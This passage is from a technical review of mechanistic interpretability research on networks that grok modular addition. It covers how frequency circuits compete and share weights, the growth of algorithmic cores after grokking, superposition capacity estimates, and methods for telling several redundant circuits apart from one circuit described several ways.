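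This may explain why networks learn far fewer frequencies once they have a trainable encoding or a second hidden layer, a question McCracken and colleagues left open. κ is 2 without either addition, and each one raises it. The arithmetic matches the direction of the change, but it ignores biases, shared weights and the errors of real neurons, so this explanation is a guess.

For κ = 2 and every odd prime p, using all frequencies equally minimizes the total strength needed. For any frequency at strength 1, the gaps between the right answer and the wrong answers at distances 1, 2, …, (p−1)/2 add up to p/2. If every gap must be at least 1, the total strength must be at least (p−1)/p. Only equal strengths of 2/p reach this minimum.

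A network that gets the largest possible margin from weights of a given size is called a maximum-margin solution. Varma and colleagues prove that once every training answer is right, larger logits always lower the loss, so training keeps pushing the margin up while weight decay holds the weights down. Morwani and colleagues analysed modular addition this way in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*. According to Sager and colleagues' summary, a network with one hidden layer approaches solutions in which each neuron has a single frequency and many neurons share the computation. The calculation for κ = 2 is consistent with this and also implies that the neurons should cover all the frequencies.

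### Which frequencies survive

When κ is above 2, the penalty rises fastest with a circuit's strength when the circuit is weakest. With κ = 3, a new frequency of strength 0.001 adds 0.01 to the penalty, ten times its strength. A frequency that starts strong therefore has an advantage over one that must grow from almost nothing, even if both would eventually be equally useful.

Ding and colleagues measured that advantage in their attention-free networks, where three to five circles usually survive. The random initial encodings contain every frequency in slightly different amounts. The researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten initial encodings, varying the other initial weights and the training examples. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal (its total strength in the initial encoding) and its survival rate was 0.85.

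They also changed the encodings by hand. A frequency made much stronger than the rest survived nearly every time, and one made much weaker rarely did. In another test they left two frequencies at substantial strength and reduced all others to 10⁻⁶. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when it started out stronger. Sometimes, though, one of the frequencies reduced to 10⁻⁶ grew back, so initial strength is evidently not the only factor.

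The early rate of change also matters. Weight decay was strong in these runs, and all signals shrank during the first steps, but those that shrank least were more likely to survive. A linear classifier given only a frequency's initial signal and its rate of change at step 4 predicted with 83.8% accuracy whether the frequency would survive.

More circles survived when Ding and colleagues widened the encoding from 16 to 128 coordinates, and also when they increased the modulus p. They compare the width to the resources in an ecosystem, since more resources can support more species. But a wider encoding also makes the circles easier to find. If the width is at least p, a linear map can extract a perfect circle of any frequency from random encodings. When they froze the encodings and trained only the later layers, with p = 59, the test loss was much lower for widths above 59 than for widths just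 below it.

To describe how the circles affect one another, they first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These contain products of pairs of signals. They fitted the recorded growth rates almost perfectly but had so many free parameters that the errors quickly accumulated when the researchers used them to predict a whole run. A set of linear equations worked better:

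dx_i/dt = a_i1 · x_1 + a_i2 · x_2 + …,

where x_i is the signal of circle i. A positive coefficient a_ij means that circle i grows faster when circle j is strong, and a negative one means that it grows more slowly. The fit remained good when the researchers forced most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones included both signs. Some pairs of circles thus appear to cooperate and others to compete, which would make sense if two frequencies help each other when they rule out different wrong answers. The coefficients are a description of the curves, however, and two signals can rise together without either one causing the other to grow.

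In the forum dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry offer a simple reason why small initial differences become large. They argue that at the random starting point, the changes that would help different circuits largely cancel out. Once one circuit has begun to form, improving it lowers the loss in a consistent direction, so it grows faster and faster until it is complete. Noise determines which circuit starts forming first. They also point out that modular addition networks often generalize without weight decay, and suggest that small starting weights can have a similar effect, since training then reaches solutions with small weights first.

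### The order in which frequencies are learned

*Alternating Gradient Flows* makes this picture more precise for a two-layer network that squares its inputs and receives each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern. In one experiment with p = 20, the pattern contained three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them one after another, from largest to smallest. Between these steps, training passed close to a saddle, a point where the loss is nearly flat and the next frequency has hardly begun to grow.

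*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the result to networks that combine a sequence of group elements. These networks also learn their waves, or the corresponding matrices for other groups, in order of importance, which the paper calls a greedy order.

In the standard task, each number is an arbitrary symbol, and such symbols contain all frequencies in equal amounts. Something other than the input must therefore determine which frequencies the network uses. The results of Ding and colleagues suggest that it is the random starting weights.

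These theories assume waves and do not explain why training produces them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* addresses this question by identifying which statistics of the training data enter the largest terms of the gradient and showing how those terms select particular frequencies. At this stage, each of these frequencies develops almost independently of the others. The analysis covers training sets with some wrong labels. It also extends to other tasks, such as XOR, where it predicts before training what structure the weights will have.

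Weight decay dominates late in training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* divides grokking into three stages and describes weight decay as removing the frequencies that are not part of the solution. This agrees with the shrinking circles that Ding and colleagues saw. But in another set of experiments, weight decay added frequencies, and their number kept rising long after the network had generalized.

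### Algorithmic cores

These experiments come from *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026). An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is necessary and sufficient for the task. Schiffman's method for finding one doesn't require guessing the algorithm first.

The method combines two measurements at one layer. The activations for many inputs show which directions vary from input to input, and the rate at which each logit responds to a small change in each activation shows which directions matter for the output. Both measurements are needed because a direction can vary a lot without affecting the answer, or have a strong effect but never vary. Multiplying the two tables of numbers and applying a singular value decomposition, a standard way of sorting directions by importance, ranks the directions by both criteria. The idea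 comes from control theory, where engineers use it to replace a large system with a smaller one that has the same behaviour.

The leading directions are only a candidate for the core. Schiffman tests whether they are sufficient by isolating them and whether they are necessary by removing them. As a check, he applied the method to three small transformers that predicted the next symbol in a random sequence with four states. In each network, three of the 64 dimensions gave the same accuracy as the full network, 74.8%, and removing those three reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The cores lay in almost perpendicular directions in the three networks, yet all three followed the same dynamics as the process that generated the sequences.

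For modular addition, Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with p = 53 on half of the 2,809 questions. They had 128-dimensional activations and 512 neurons per layer, and they grokked after about 800 passes through the training data. He then fitted a matrix that turns the average core activation for an answer c into the one for c + 1. In the Clock, adding 1 rotates every circle, and each rotation gives the matrix a pair of eigenvalues of size 1 whose angle identifies the frequency. The eigenvalues were mostly smaller than 1 before grokking and moved to size 1 at grokking. The method thus found the circles without assuming they were there, and each network already had more than one.

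### Cores that grow after grokking

Schiffman continued training to pass 20,000, with strong weight decay throughout. The cores grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions, and the number of frequencies approached 26, the maximum for p = 53. He also copied the networks at pass 900 and trained the copies without weight decay. Their cores stayed small and kept a few frequencies. Both versions used dropout, which switches off a random 10% of activations during training, so dropout alone does not cause the growth. It is less clear whether weight decay would cause it without dropout, because dropout also discourages a network from depending on a few components.

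The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed during the growth, but the number Schiffman had to remove to reduce the network to guessing increased. At pass 2,000, keeping the top 10 dimensions preserved the accuracy, but breaking the network required removing the top 18. Ranking the directions lowered both numbers. When he used the same directions in random order, it took 44 on average to preserve the accuracy and 49 to break the network.

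Schiffman concludes that the network stores the same computation redundantly in many frequencies, but his two thresholds only partly support this. He counts a core as sufficient if accuracy stays within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's, and he counts the network as broken once accuracy falls to 3.8% or below, which is twice the accuracy of guessing. If removing the 10 sufficient dimensions left 30% accuracy, the network would not count as broken, but the remaining dimensions would be only a partial circuit and could not replace the first. Near-perfect accuracy after the removal would be needed to show that the network has a complete spare.

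The largest core sizes also need some care, because they include directions that the method had not ranked by importance. For each network, Schiffman takes the largest of three numbers: how many dimensions are sufficient for the task, how many he has to remove before the network fails at it, and how many account for 99% of the combined activity and effect on the output. The method can rank at most 53 directions because there are 53 possible symbols. After pass 7,000, 30% of the measurements exceeded that limit, and the largest was 68.

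### Does minimizing the weights explain the growth?

Schiffman's explanation is that spreading a computation over all frequencies takes the least weight. After grokking, the loss is so small that weight decay dominates training. If frequency k has amplitude α_k, his model minimizes the sum of all α_k² while requiring

α_1 · ψ_1 + α_2 · ψ_2 + … ≥ δ, where ψ_k = 1 − cos(2πk/p).

Here δ is the required margin, and ψ_k is frequency k's contribution to it. The optimal solution makes each amplitude proportional to ψ_k, so every frequency is active.

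One of the model's two simplifications is that it ignores every wrong answer except the one that is off by one. The quantity ψ_k is the gap between the right answer and that neighbouring answer. In the solution with the lowest penalty, this gap is δ, but the gap to every other wrong answer is only two thirds of δ, so the true margin is smaller than required. Taking all wrong answers into account changes the solution to equal amplitudes for all frequencies, but the penalty still falls in proportion to 1/p for large p, so the main conclusion holds.

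The other simplification is the penalty of α_k², which assumes that the weights grow in proportion to the amplitude. This is the case κ = 1 in the model of Varma and colleagues, where dividing the amplitude among several circuits lowers the penalty even if the circuits are identical. The spread over many frequencies therefore follows almost directly from the assumption. If each frequency has its own encoding, neurons and output weights, κ is at least 3. With κ = 3 and Schiffman's single wrong answer, the penalty is smallest when all the amplitude is in frequency 26. With κ = 3 and all wrong answers, using a handful of frequencies has about the same penalty as using all of them, as in the example with p = 59. The penalty then doesn't explain why a network would go from seven frequencies to 26.

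The growth of the cores is an observation that does not depend on the model, but the explanation works only if the effective κ in these transformers is well below the number of layers. That could happen if the frequencies share most of their weights and differ mainly in one layer. Other features of training could also be responsible. The optimizer, AdamW, shrinks all weights proportionally and rescales the gradients separately, so it does not minimize the exact penalty that either model assumes.

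Schiffman's 26 frequencies also conflict with the results of Ding and colleagues, who found only three to five under strong weight decay. Ding and colleagues counted circles with a substantial signal in the encoding, while Schiffman's count relied on eigenvalues of size 1, which show that a rotation is clean regardless of its strength. Some of the 26 frequencies might therefore be too weak to appear in Ding and colleagues' count, although the rising number of dimensions needed to break the networks suggests that they are not all negligible.

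### A prediction for the grokking delay

Schiffman uses the same model to predict how long a network takes to grok after it has memorized the training set. Weight decay shrinks the margin at a rate proportional to its size, while the task pushes it up. He assumes that this push is proportional to the weight decay and to the number of available frequencies, and therefore to p. The margin then rises toward a ceiling that is also proportional to p, and grokking happens when it reaches δ. The delay comes out as

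τ = −Ω · ln(1 − p_crit/p) ≈ Ω · p_crit/p for large p.

The constant Ω is inversely proportional to the weight decay. Below the modulus p_crit, the ceiling is too low and the network never groks.

The formula fits well. For p = 53, Schiffman varied the weight decay from 0.3 to 3, with 12 networks per setting. The delay was proportional to the weight decay to the power −0.95, and the formula predicts −1. For moduli from 31 to 101, he found Ω ≈ 3,800 steps and p_crit ≈ 21, which give delays of about 4,300 steps for p = 31 and 900 for p = 101. Networks with p = 11, 13 and 17 had not grokked after 50,000 steps. One-layer transformers gave similar results.

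A larger modulus also means more training examples, so Schiffman ran two controls with p = 31. In one, a single network learned two to four separate copies of the task, each with its own symbols. In the other, every number had two or three interchangeable symbols. Both controls added examples without adding frequencies. The delay stayed near the prediction for p = 31, at 18 to 34% above it with copies and 10 to 16% below it with extra symbols. The delay would have been two to four times shorter if the number of examples had set it.

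That rules out the raw number of examples as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the account by Varma and colleagues, in which memorizing becomes less efficient relative to generalizing. Each copy of the task requires both a new table to memorize and a new set of circles, so the relative efficiency of the two stays the same. With interchangeable symbols, a network could first merge the symbols and then memorize the original table. The failures at small p have a similar explanation. Varma and colleagues noted that if there are few possible inputs, the generalizing circuit may not be more efficient even when the network trains on all of them. For p = 17, half the table is only about 145 examples.

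The networks also seem to fit the formula imperfectly. The push toward a larger margin is proportional to p only if all the frequencies contribute from the start. At grokking, the cores for p = 53 had about 15 dimensions, enough for seven of the 26 frequencies. The fit is better for p = 31, where nine or ten of the 15 frequencies held 90% of the wave strength in the encoding.

If cores grow this way, researchers who want to understand a network should look at it soon after it generalizes. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay to zero at that point, which kept cores compact in his experiments.

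### How the learning rule spreads the work

The number of neurons in a circuit can change even if the number of frequencies doesn't. When Sager and colleagues equalized the training signal, the same algorithm occupied 254 of 256 neurons instead of 154, but training loss, margin and total weight norm differed by only a few percent. The concentrated and distributed circuits are almost equally efficient, so efficiency can't explain why training ends with one or the other. One would expect this if copying a neuron doesn't reduce efficiency.

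Sager and colleagues explain this in terms of individual neurons. In each training step, a gradient updates a neuron's incoming weights, and weight decay also shrinks them. Sager and colleagues call the size of this gradient the neuron's credit. If a neuron's credit is small relative to weight decay, its outgoing weights become small and it stops contributing to the computation. In ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons became nearly unused. Rescaling every neuron's gradient to the same size, without changing its direction, keeps them all in use.

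The circuit became concentrated in fewer neurons while the network was moving from memorizing to generalizing. When the network had just memorized the training set, all neurons took part about equally. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, participation had fallen to between 59 and 67% of the layer, and it changed little afterwards. Sager and colleagues could still reverse this in a finished network. When they switched it to equalized gradients, the computation spread across more neurons again, and test accuracy stayed above 95% throughout.

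The equalization has to apply to each neuron separately. When groups of eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor, the circuit stayed concentrated. Of the eight alternative optimizers tested, only Nero, which rescales each neuron individually, produced a distributed circuit. Deep feedback control, a training method that doesn't use ordinary gradients, left about 235 neurons active.

The figure of 254 neurons is based on the sizes of the outgoing weights and makes the spread look more even than it is. Under a measure that also includes the neurons' activity, participation rose from 34 to 81%. Under one based on how much removing each neuron changes the right answer's logit, it rose from 42 to 80%. Average test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6%.

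Each kind of circuit has practical advantages. Distributed circuits cope better with random deletions, but concentrated ones tolerated more pruning when the researchers chose which neurons to remove. Concentrated circuits also adapted about twice as fast when the network had to learn subtraction instead of addition, largely because it could use neurons that had been idle. The difference in the number of neurons used is extreme in wider networks. In a network with 2,048 neurons, ordinary training used 332 and equalized training used 2,046.

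### Is there room for all of them?

Kaarel and Dmitry also suggest that networks may be too small to hold every circuit that generalizes, even though they usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. The circuits would then have to compete for space, which would explain why a network contains several circuits but not every possible one. Neurons could still be copied freely, since a network could hold many copies of each of the few algorithms that training selects.

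In modular addition, each circle needs two dimensions, so the 128-dimensional encodings of Ding and colleagues could hold all 29 circles for p = 59, yet only three to five survived. The size of the encoding therefore doesn't limit the number of circles in these networks. The number of neurons is more likely to be the limit, because a frequency needs many neurons with different phases to produce accurate logits. Ding and colleagues' networks had 100 neurons in each hidden layer, or three to four for every possible frequency. The network of Nanda and colleagues, which kept five frequencies, had about nine for each possible frequency, and Schiffman's transformers, which came close to using every frequency, had about 20. A comparison of three networks with different architectures and training settings can't establish that more neurons let more frequencies survive. Widening only the hidden layer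 and counting the surviving frequencies would test this.

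## How do coexisting circuits share or divide the weights?

Frequencies may have to compete for neurons, but in the layers before and after the neurons they can all use the same weights.

### Own weights and own directions

Two circuits can share weights and still be separable. Suppose circuit A has strength 3 and circuit B has strength 1, and the network stores their sum, 4, in one weight and their difference, 2, in another. Both circuits use both weights, but half the sum of the weights is A's strength and half their difference is B's, so a later layer can read either strength without interference from the other circuit. On a graph with the two weights as coordinates, A and B lie along perpendicular diagonals. Changing both weights to 3 removes B and leaves A intact.

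An experimenter can remove a circuit that has its own weights by setting those weights to zero. Removing a circuit that has only its own direction is harder, because the experimenter needs to know the direction.

### One network, part by part

The encoding matrix in the five-frequency network of Nanda and colleagues has 128 weights for each of the 113 numbers. Each frequency occupies a plane in this 128-dimensional space, with one direction for the cosine and one for the sine, so five frequencies need only ten dimensions. The circuits have their own directions, but a single weight can contribute to all five frequencies.

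The Fourier transform that Nanda and colleagues used to find the circles gives only one size per wave, so it doesn't show whether the planes are perpendicular, though there is ample room for them to be.

The attention heads are partly divided. The network reads its answer at an "=" symbol that follows a and b, and each head divides its attention almost entirely between the two numbers. The share that goes to a is close to

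0.5 + α · (cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β · (sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

where α and β are constants and w belongs to a single frequency. This formula accounts for about 98 to 99% of the variance in each head's attention. The frequency is 35 in head 0, 52 in head 2, and 42 in heads 1 and 3.

A Fourier transform of what each head copies shows which circuits use it. Heads 0 and 2 copy almost nothing except their own frequency, so each of them belongs to one circuit. Heads 1 and 3 copy all five frequencies, in nearly the same way. If head 1 gives a share s to a and 1 − s to b, head 3 does the opposite, and their outputs add up to

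s · V(a) + (1 − s) · V(b) + (1 − s) · V(a) + s · V(b) = V(a) + V(b),

where V is what they copy. The attention pattern drops out, and all five circuits receive the plain sum of the two encodings. Deleting only one of these heads would leave the other's frequency-42 pattern mixed into every circuit. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the encodings small and that the network uses this pair of heads to enlarge them.

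The circuits also share the encoding of the "=" symbol, which a skip connection carries past the attention heads to the neurons. This encoding isn't tied to any frequency, and it is the same on every question, so it contains no information about a or b. But setting it to zero raises the loss to 19.1, far worse than random guessing. Every circuit evidently depends on this constant, so an isolation test that zeroes it could make a working circuit look broken.

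The weights divide most clearly at the hidden neurons. Each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so sorting the 433 single-frequency neurons into clusters also sorts their weights into blocks. The other 79 neurons are harder to assign. Nanda and colleagues left these 79 unchanged when they replaced the 433 with formulas. In a stricter test, they kept only the part of each neuron's activity that follows cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) at a key frequency, and the loss fell to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Neither test removed the 79 neurons, so it is unclear how much the five circuits depend on them.

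The circuits share weights again after the neurons. One set of weights maps the neurons' activations to a 128-dimensional space, and a second set, the output matrix, maps that space to 113 logits, one for each possible answer. In the output matrix, the 128 weights for each answer serve all five frequencies. The clusters' output weights looked separate only because Nanda and colleagues had multiplied the two sets together, which gives each neuron its own list of effects on the logits.

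Two frequency circuits can share every weight in the encoding even though they share almost no single-frequency neurons.

### Neurons that serve two frequencies

Even the division by neurons is only approximate in small networks. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons with a second frequency become rarer as layers widen, which suggests that neurons take on a second frequency mainly when a layer has few neurons. In Yip and colleagues' networks, the second frequency corrected the Pizza's errors on nearly opposite pairs.

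McCracken and colleagues could describe each first-layer neuron with waves of a single frequency. For neurons in later layers, they fitted a sum with a term for every frequency in the first layer. The assignment of neurons to single frequencies is therefore established only for the first layer. The sum fits the later neurons well, but this doesn't prove that each of them mixes frequencies.

### Superposition and what it costs

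A network with more circuits than a layer has dimensions can't give each circuit its own neurons or even its own perpendicular direction in that layer, but it can use nearly perpendicular ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer of dimension n representing many more than n features as directions.

A plane can hold three signals instead of two if their directions are 120° apart. If signal A alone is active with strength 1, a neuron that reads B's direction receives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so there is no error. But if A and B are both active with strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference.

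In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen directions are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√D in D dimensions, or 0.09 for D = 128. When ten other signals are active, their random contributions to a reading add up to about 0.28, compared with a true signal of 1. When a hundred are active, they add up to about 0.88 and the true signal is hard to recognize, so superposition works only if few stored signals are active at once.

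Storing signals this way is easier than computing with them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) applies the phrase "computing in superposition" only to networks that use more features than they have neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer network that takes m on-or-off inputs and approximately computes, for every pair, whether both are on. The number of neurons is proportional to m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs, while m^(2/3) is 100.

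### How many circuits fit into one network?

The forum post *Circuits in Superposition* extended this idea from single logical operations to whole small networks. Its main conclusion was that the number of small networks that fit into a large one grows with the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons. Its error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where errors compound. A follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, fixed the construction and kept the main conclusion.

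The corrected version starts with T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and a large network with D neurons per layer. It copies each circuit neuron into several neurons of the large network and averages the copies to read the circuit neuron's value. Any two circuits share at most one neuron in each layer, so an active circuit can disturb only one of the copies. The construction also reshuffles the assignment from layer to layer so the same circuits don't keep disturbing one another.

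The largest source of error appears from the second layer onward. Signals from active circuits leak into idle ones, whose weights are still in the network, and return as noise to the active circuits in the next layer. An experiment on a network with one computing layer would miss this problem entirely. To keep the noise below the signal for every input, T can be at most about

D² / (z² · d²),

again apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here z is the number of circuits active on any one input. With D = 1,000 and d = 10, there is room for 100 circuits with neurons of their own. The formula gives 10,000 if only one circuit is active at a time, 400 if five are, and 100 if ten are, at which point superposition gains nothing.

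The estimate assumes that the number of active circuits is far below D/d, that idle circuits have zero activity and are unaffected by small amounts of noise, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Extra copies of each neuron reduce noise, but they make it harder to ensure that no two circuits share more than one neuron. According to an author's comment under *Rotations in Superposition*, a later post in the series, six copies was the most the example network could hold while meeting this condition.

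Modular addition doesn't meet these assumptions, because all the frequencies are active on every question, so z equals T. The assumptions require z to be far smaller than D/d, the number of circuits that would fit if each had its own neurons. Superposition therefore offers no advantage for circuits that are always active together, which is consistent with trained networks dividing their neurons by frequency.

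Computing in superposition could matter more in a language model, where each task comes up rarely. Suppose a network already holds as many circuits as the formula allows, and we give each one a spare that runs beside it. Twice as many circuits are then active at once, so the total that fits falls to a quarter. Half of those are spares, so the network holds only an eighth as many different circuits as before. If each circuit had its own neurons, adding spares would only halve the number. So if language models do compute in superposition, complete spares would greatly reduce how many different circuits they can hold.

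Whether trained networks compute this way is uncertain. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* reports that a later study found one of its mechanisms in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, most of them zero or negligible, while the circuits in its toy model were dense. *Circuits in Superposition* says that real networks probably don't work exactly like its construction.

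### Several tasks in one network

A network trained on several tasks must hold several mechanisms, so it is a useful test of how mechanisms share weights. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers with about 300,000 weights to compute both x + y and xy modulo 97. Other networks also computed x² + y². Each task had its own final output matrix, and the tasks shared all other weights. The networks learned all their tasks when trained with weight decay, usually multiplication first and addition last, but never generalized without it.

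Xu describes the sharing in two incompatible ways. Xu writes in one passage that the tasks use overlapping directions in the weights "rather than disjoint modules", and in another that the network keeps the tasks apart "via geometric separation rather than superposition".

The main evidence for separation is that the output matrices of different tasks are nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.08 in absolute value. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because random matrices of this size would also be nearly perpendicular. Each matrix has 97 × 128 = 12,416 weights, and two random lists of that length would typically have a cosine of about 0.009. The cosines in the three-task networks were about that small and stayed near zero throughout training, so they don't suggest that the network learned the separation. Two tasks can also use the same direction even when their matrices are perpendicular.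 For example, if one task uses a direction to recognize the answer 5 and another uses it to recognize the answer 8, the shared direction adds nothing to the cosine.

The evidence for overlap comes from how the weights moved during training. Xu found the directions in which the weights moved most and rebuilt the finished network from the initial weights plus movement along a few of these directions. On average, four to eight directions were enough for over 90% test accuracy on every task. Xu reports that accuracy stays near chance, about 1%, until the last necessary direction is added. But in one of the three-task networks, a single direction gave 20% accuracy on addition, 37% on multiplication and 48% on sums of squares. Movement along this direction improved all three tasks, so the network learned them at least partly together.

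### Does failure under compression rule out redundancy?

Xu also claims that the finished solutions have "no redundancy" because every attempt to compress them failed. In the two-task networks, the tests had these results:

| Change to the network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep 64 of 128 directions in each matrix of weight changes | about 1% |
| Keep all 128 directions | 99.6% for addition, 99.9% for multiplication |
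| Keep the larger half of the weight changes | about 1% |
| Shrink or enlarge all weight changes by 5% | about 1% |

All of these tests altered the change in the weights since the start of training, rather than the finished weights. With the strongest weight decay Xu used, each step multiplies the existing weights by 0.999. After 13,000 steps, roughly when these networks generalized, this decay alone would leave about two millionths of the random starting values, so the recorded change includes their removal.

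This affects every row of the table. A random starting matrix uses all 128 directions, so the change that removes it must too, even if the finished matrix needs only ten. Discarding the smaller half of the changes returns those weights to their random starting values rather than setting them to zero. Shrinking the change by 5% makes each weight 95% of its finished value plus 5% of its starting value. The tests therefore show that the network fails when its starting weights are partly restored, but not whether the finished weights could be compressed.

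A standard pruning test can fail in a redundant network, as the example with weights 4 and 2 shows. Pruning by size would set the smaller weight to zero. A, which is half the sum of the weights, would then fall from 3 to 2, and B, which is half the difference, would rise from 1 to 2. Removing B along its own direction changes both weights but leaves A unchanged. A network with several spare frequencies could fail for the same reason if pruning damages every frequency a little instead of removing a few completely. The choice of directions also matters. Schiffman's networks needed far fewer directions when he ranked them by importance.

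Xu didn't test for redundancy across frequencies, which would require finding each task's frequencies in the finished network and completely removing different combinations of them.

Elsewhere, Xu argues that these networks do have redundancy in the routes that training can take. During training, Xu removed a fraction of each update's component outside the main directions of movement. Removing 10 to 25% of this component prevented the two-task network from generalizing, but with 50% removed, the network generalized late. Xu attributes this to the larger disturbance opening up an alternative route. The result comes from one random seed and one weight decay setting, and having several routes to a solution doesn't mean that the finished network contains several solutions.

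### Making a network hold several predictors

Engineers have also deliberately built networks that hold several complete predictors. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of weights and retrieved them individually. They could train each model for thousands of steps with little effect on the others.

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2021), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, made the predictors run at the same time. They gave an image classifier several inputs and outputs. During training, each input received a different, randomly chosen image, and each output had to classify only its own image. The other images didn't help with this, so mixing in their signals could only add noise. Most hidden features ended up responding to one input, so training had divided the network into subnetworks.

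At test time, every input receives the same image, and the network averages the outputs. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, three subnetworks raised accuracy from about 80% to 82% with hardly any additional weights. The best number of subnetworks was usually between two and four. These networks contain several circuits that generalize on the same task, each with its own output to test, but only because the training forced them to be separate, which ordinary training on modular addition does not do.

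A successor, *DataMUX* (2022), used a similar idea to make transformers process up to 40 different inputs in one pass. It was designed for speed, so it doesn't combine several answers to the same question.

### Strategies that compete and cooperate

Circuits that develop without such pressure can share parts even when they compete. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences of labelled images followed by an image to label. With in-context learning, the network finds the matching image earlier in the sequence and copies its label, which works even if that image-label pair did not appear in training. Another strategy uses image-label pairs memorized in the weights but still needs the right label to appear in the sequence.

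In-context learning appeared early in training, and the partly memorized strategy later replaced it. But the two strategies shared subcircuits, and in this set-up in-context learning could emerge quickly only if the other strategy was slowly developing at the same time. The researchers call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition". Removing one strategy, including the shared subcircuits, would also damage the other. So if neither strategy worked after the other was removed, that would not show that the network had only one.

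### Splitting the weights directly

Most of these methods start from a guess about the mechanism, such as a set of frequencies. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by splitting the weights into pieces. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an attribution-based version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. This method represents the network's weights as a sum of components. Each component has a value for every weight, so several components can share a weight. An optimizer adjusts the components, which must add up to the original weights. Only a few components should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that its matrices use few directions.

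*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method easier to train. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. For every input, it estimates which pieces the network needs, then weakens the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to transformers, including the small language model GPT-2.

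Both versions recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, but those mechanisms handled different inputs. Neither version's original paper separates two circuits for the same task, and requiring few active components per input does little to separate them. All five frequencies in a modular addition network are active on every input, so one component containing them all would meet that requirement as well as several separate ones. The simplicity requirement could still separate the frequencies' directions, but researchers would then have to group the resulting pieces into circuits. Grouping pieces that are active on the same inputs would put all the frequencies back together.

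If two circuits are duplicates, the method would keep both copies when it checks logits, but when it checks only answers, it could discard either copy and return a single circuit.

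## How can several circuits be told apart from one circuit described several ways?

Parameter decomposition and several other methods can return a single circuit from a network that has two. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a search can return ten different circuits that all describe one mechanism. Removing parts one at a time can't rule out either mistake.

### Removing parts in every combination

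The network in the earlier example has three parts, A, B and C, that each add 2 points to the right answer's score, while the strongest wrong answer always scores 3. An experimenter has eight choices of which parts to remove, including none or all of them.

| Removed | Left | Right answer's score | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | right |
| A | B, C | 4 | 1 | right |
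| B | A, C | 4 | 1 | right |
| C | A, B | 4 | 1 | right |
| A, B | C | 2 | −1 | wrong |
| A, C | B | 2 | −1 | wrong |
| B, C | A | 2 | −1 | wrong |
| A, B, C | nothing | 0 | −3 | wrong |

No single part looks necessary or sufficient from the answers alone. The margins are more informative, because every removal lowers them by 2 points.

For parts that can replace each other, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a different experiment, which runs the network on an altered input that makes it fail, then restores one part at a time to its value on the original input. If either of two parts is enough, restoring either one corrects the answer. Chen and colleagues combine this experiment with removing parts. If the parts in a group matter only when removed, the network needs all of them (an AND gate). If they matter only when restored, any one of them is enough (an OR gate). If they matter in both experiments,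 their effects add up. The search for parts that matter has to be equally strict in both experiments, or the method misclassifies some parts whose effects add up.

In the three-part network, restoring one part adds only 2 points to the right answer's score, so neither experiment changes any of the network's answers. Both experiments do change the scores, and someone using the method would correctly conclude from them that the parts' contributions add together. The method still wouldn't show how many parts the network needs.

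Testing every combination of components shows whether a network has several circuits or one circuit described several ways. The tests produce a list of minimal sufficient sets and a list of minimal breaking sets. A minimal sufficient set can do the task alone, but none of its smaller subsets can. Removing a minimal breaking set makes the network fail, but removing only some of its members does not.

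| Network | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal breaking sets |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| A or B enough | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A enough, or B with C | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} |
| Any two of A, B and C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

The sufficient sets are the candidate circuits, and the breaking sets show how much damage the network can survive. In all four networks, every breaking set contains at least one member of every sufficient set, since otherwise a working circuit would remain. A network with two circuits that share no parts can therefore survive the loss of any single part. But surviving any single loss doesn't prove that a network has two separate circuits. The three-part network survives any single loss, even though any two of its sufficient sets share a part.

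Counting minimal sufficient sets is a poor way to count separate circuits. In the earlier example, where any three of six frequencies are enough, there are 20 such sets, but at most two of them can be separate, meaning that they share no frequencies.

Yavuz found a similar excess in a language model after testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. A subset counted as effective if zeroing it reduced the margin at least half as much as zeroing all 12 did. Each question had between 15 and 306 minimal effective subsets, and for eight of the ten questions, some of these subsets shared no neurons. But the neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, so the subsets were different selections from one pool of neurons.

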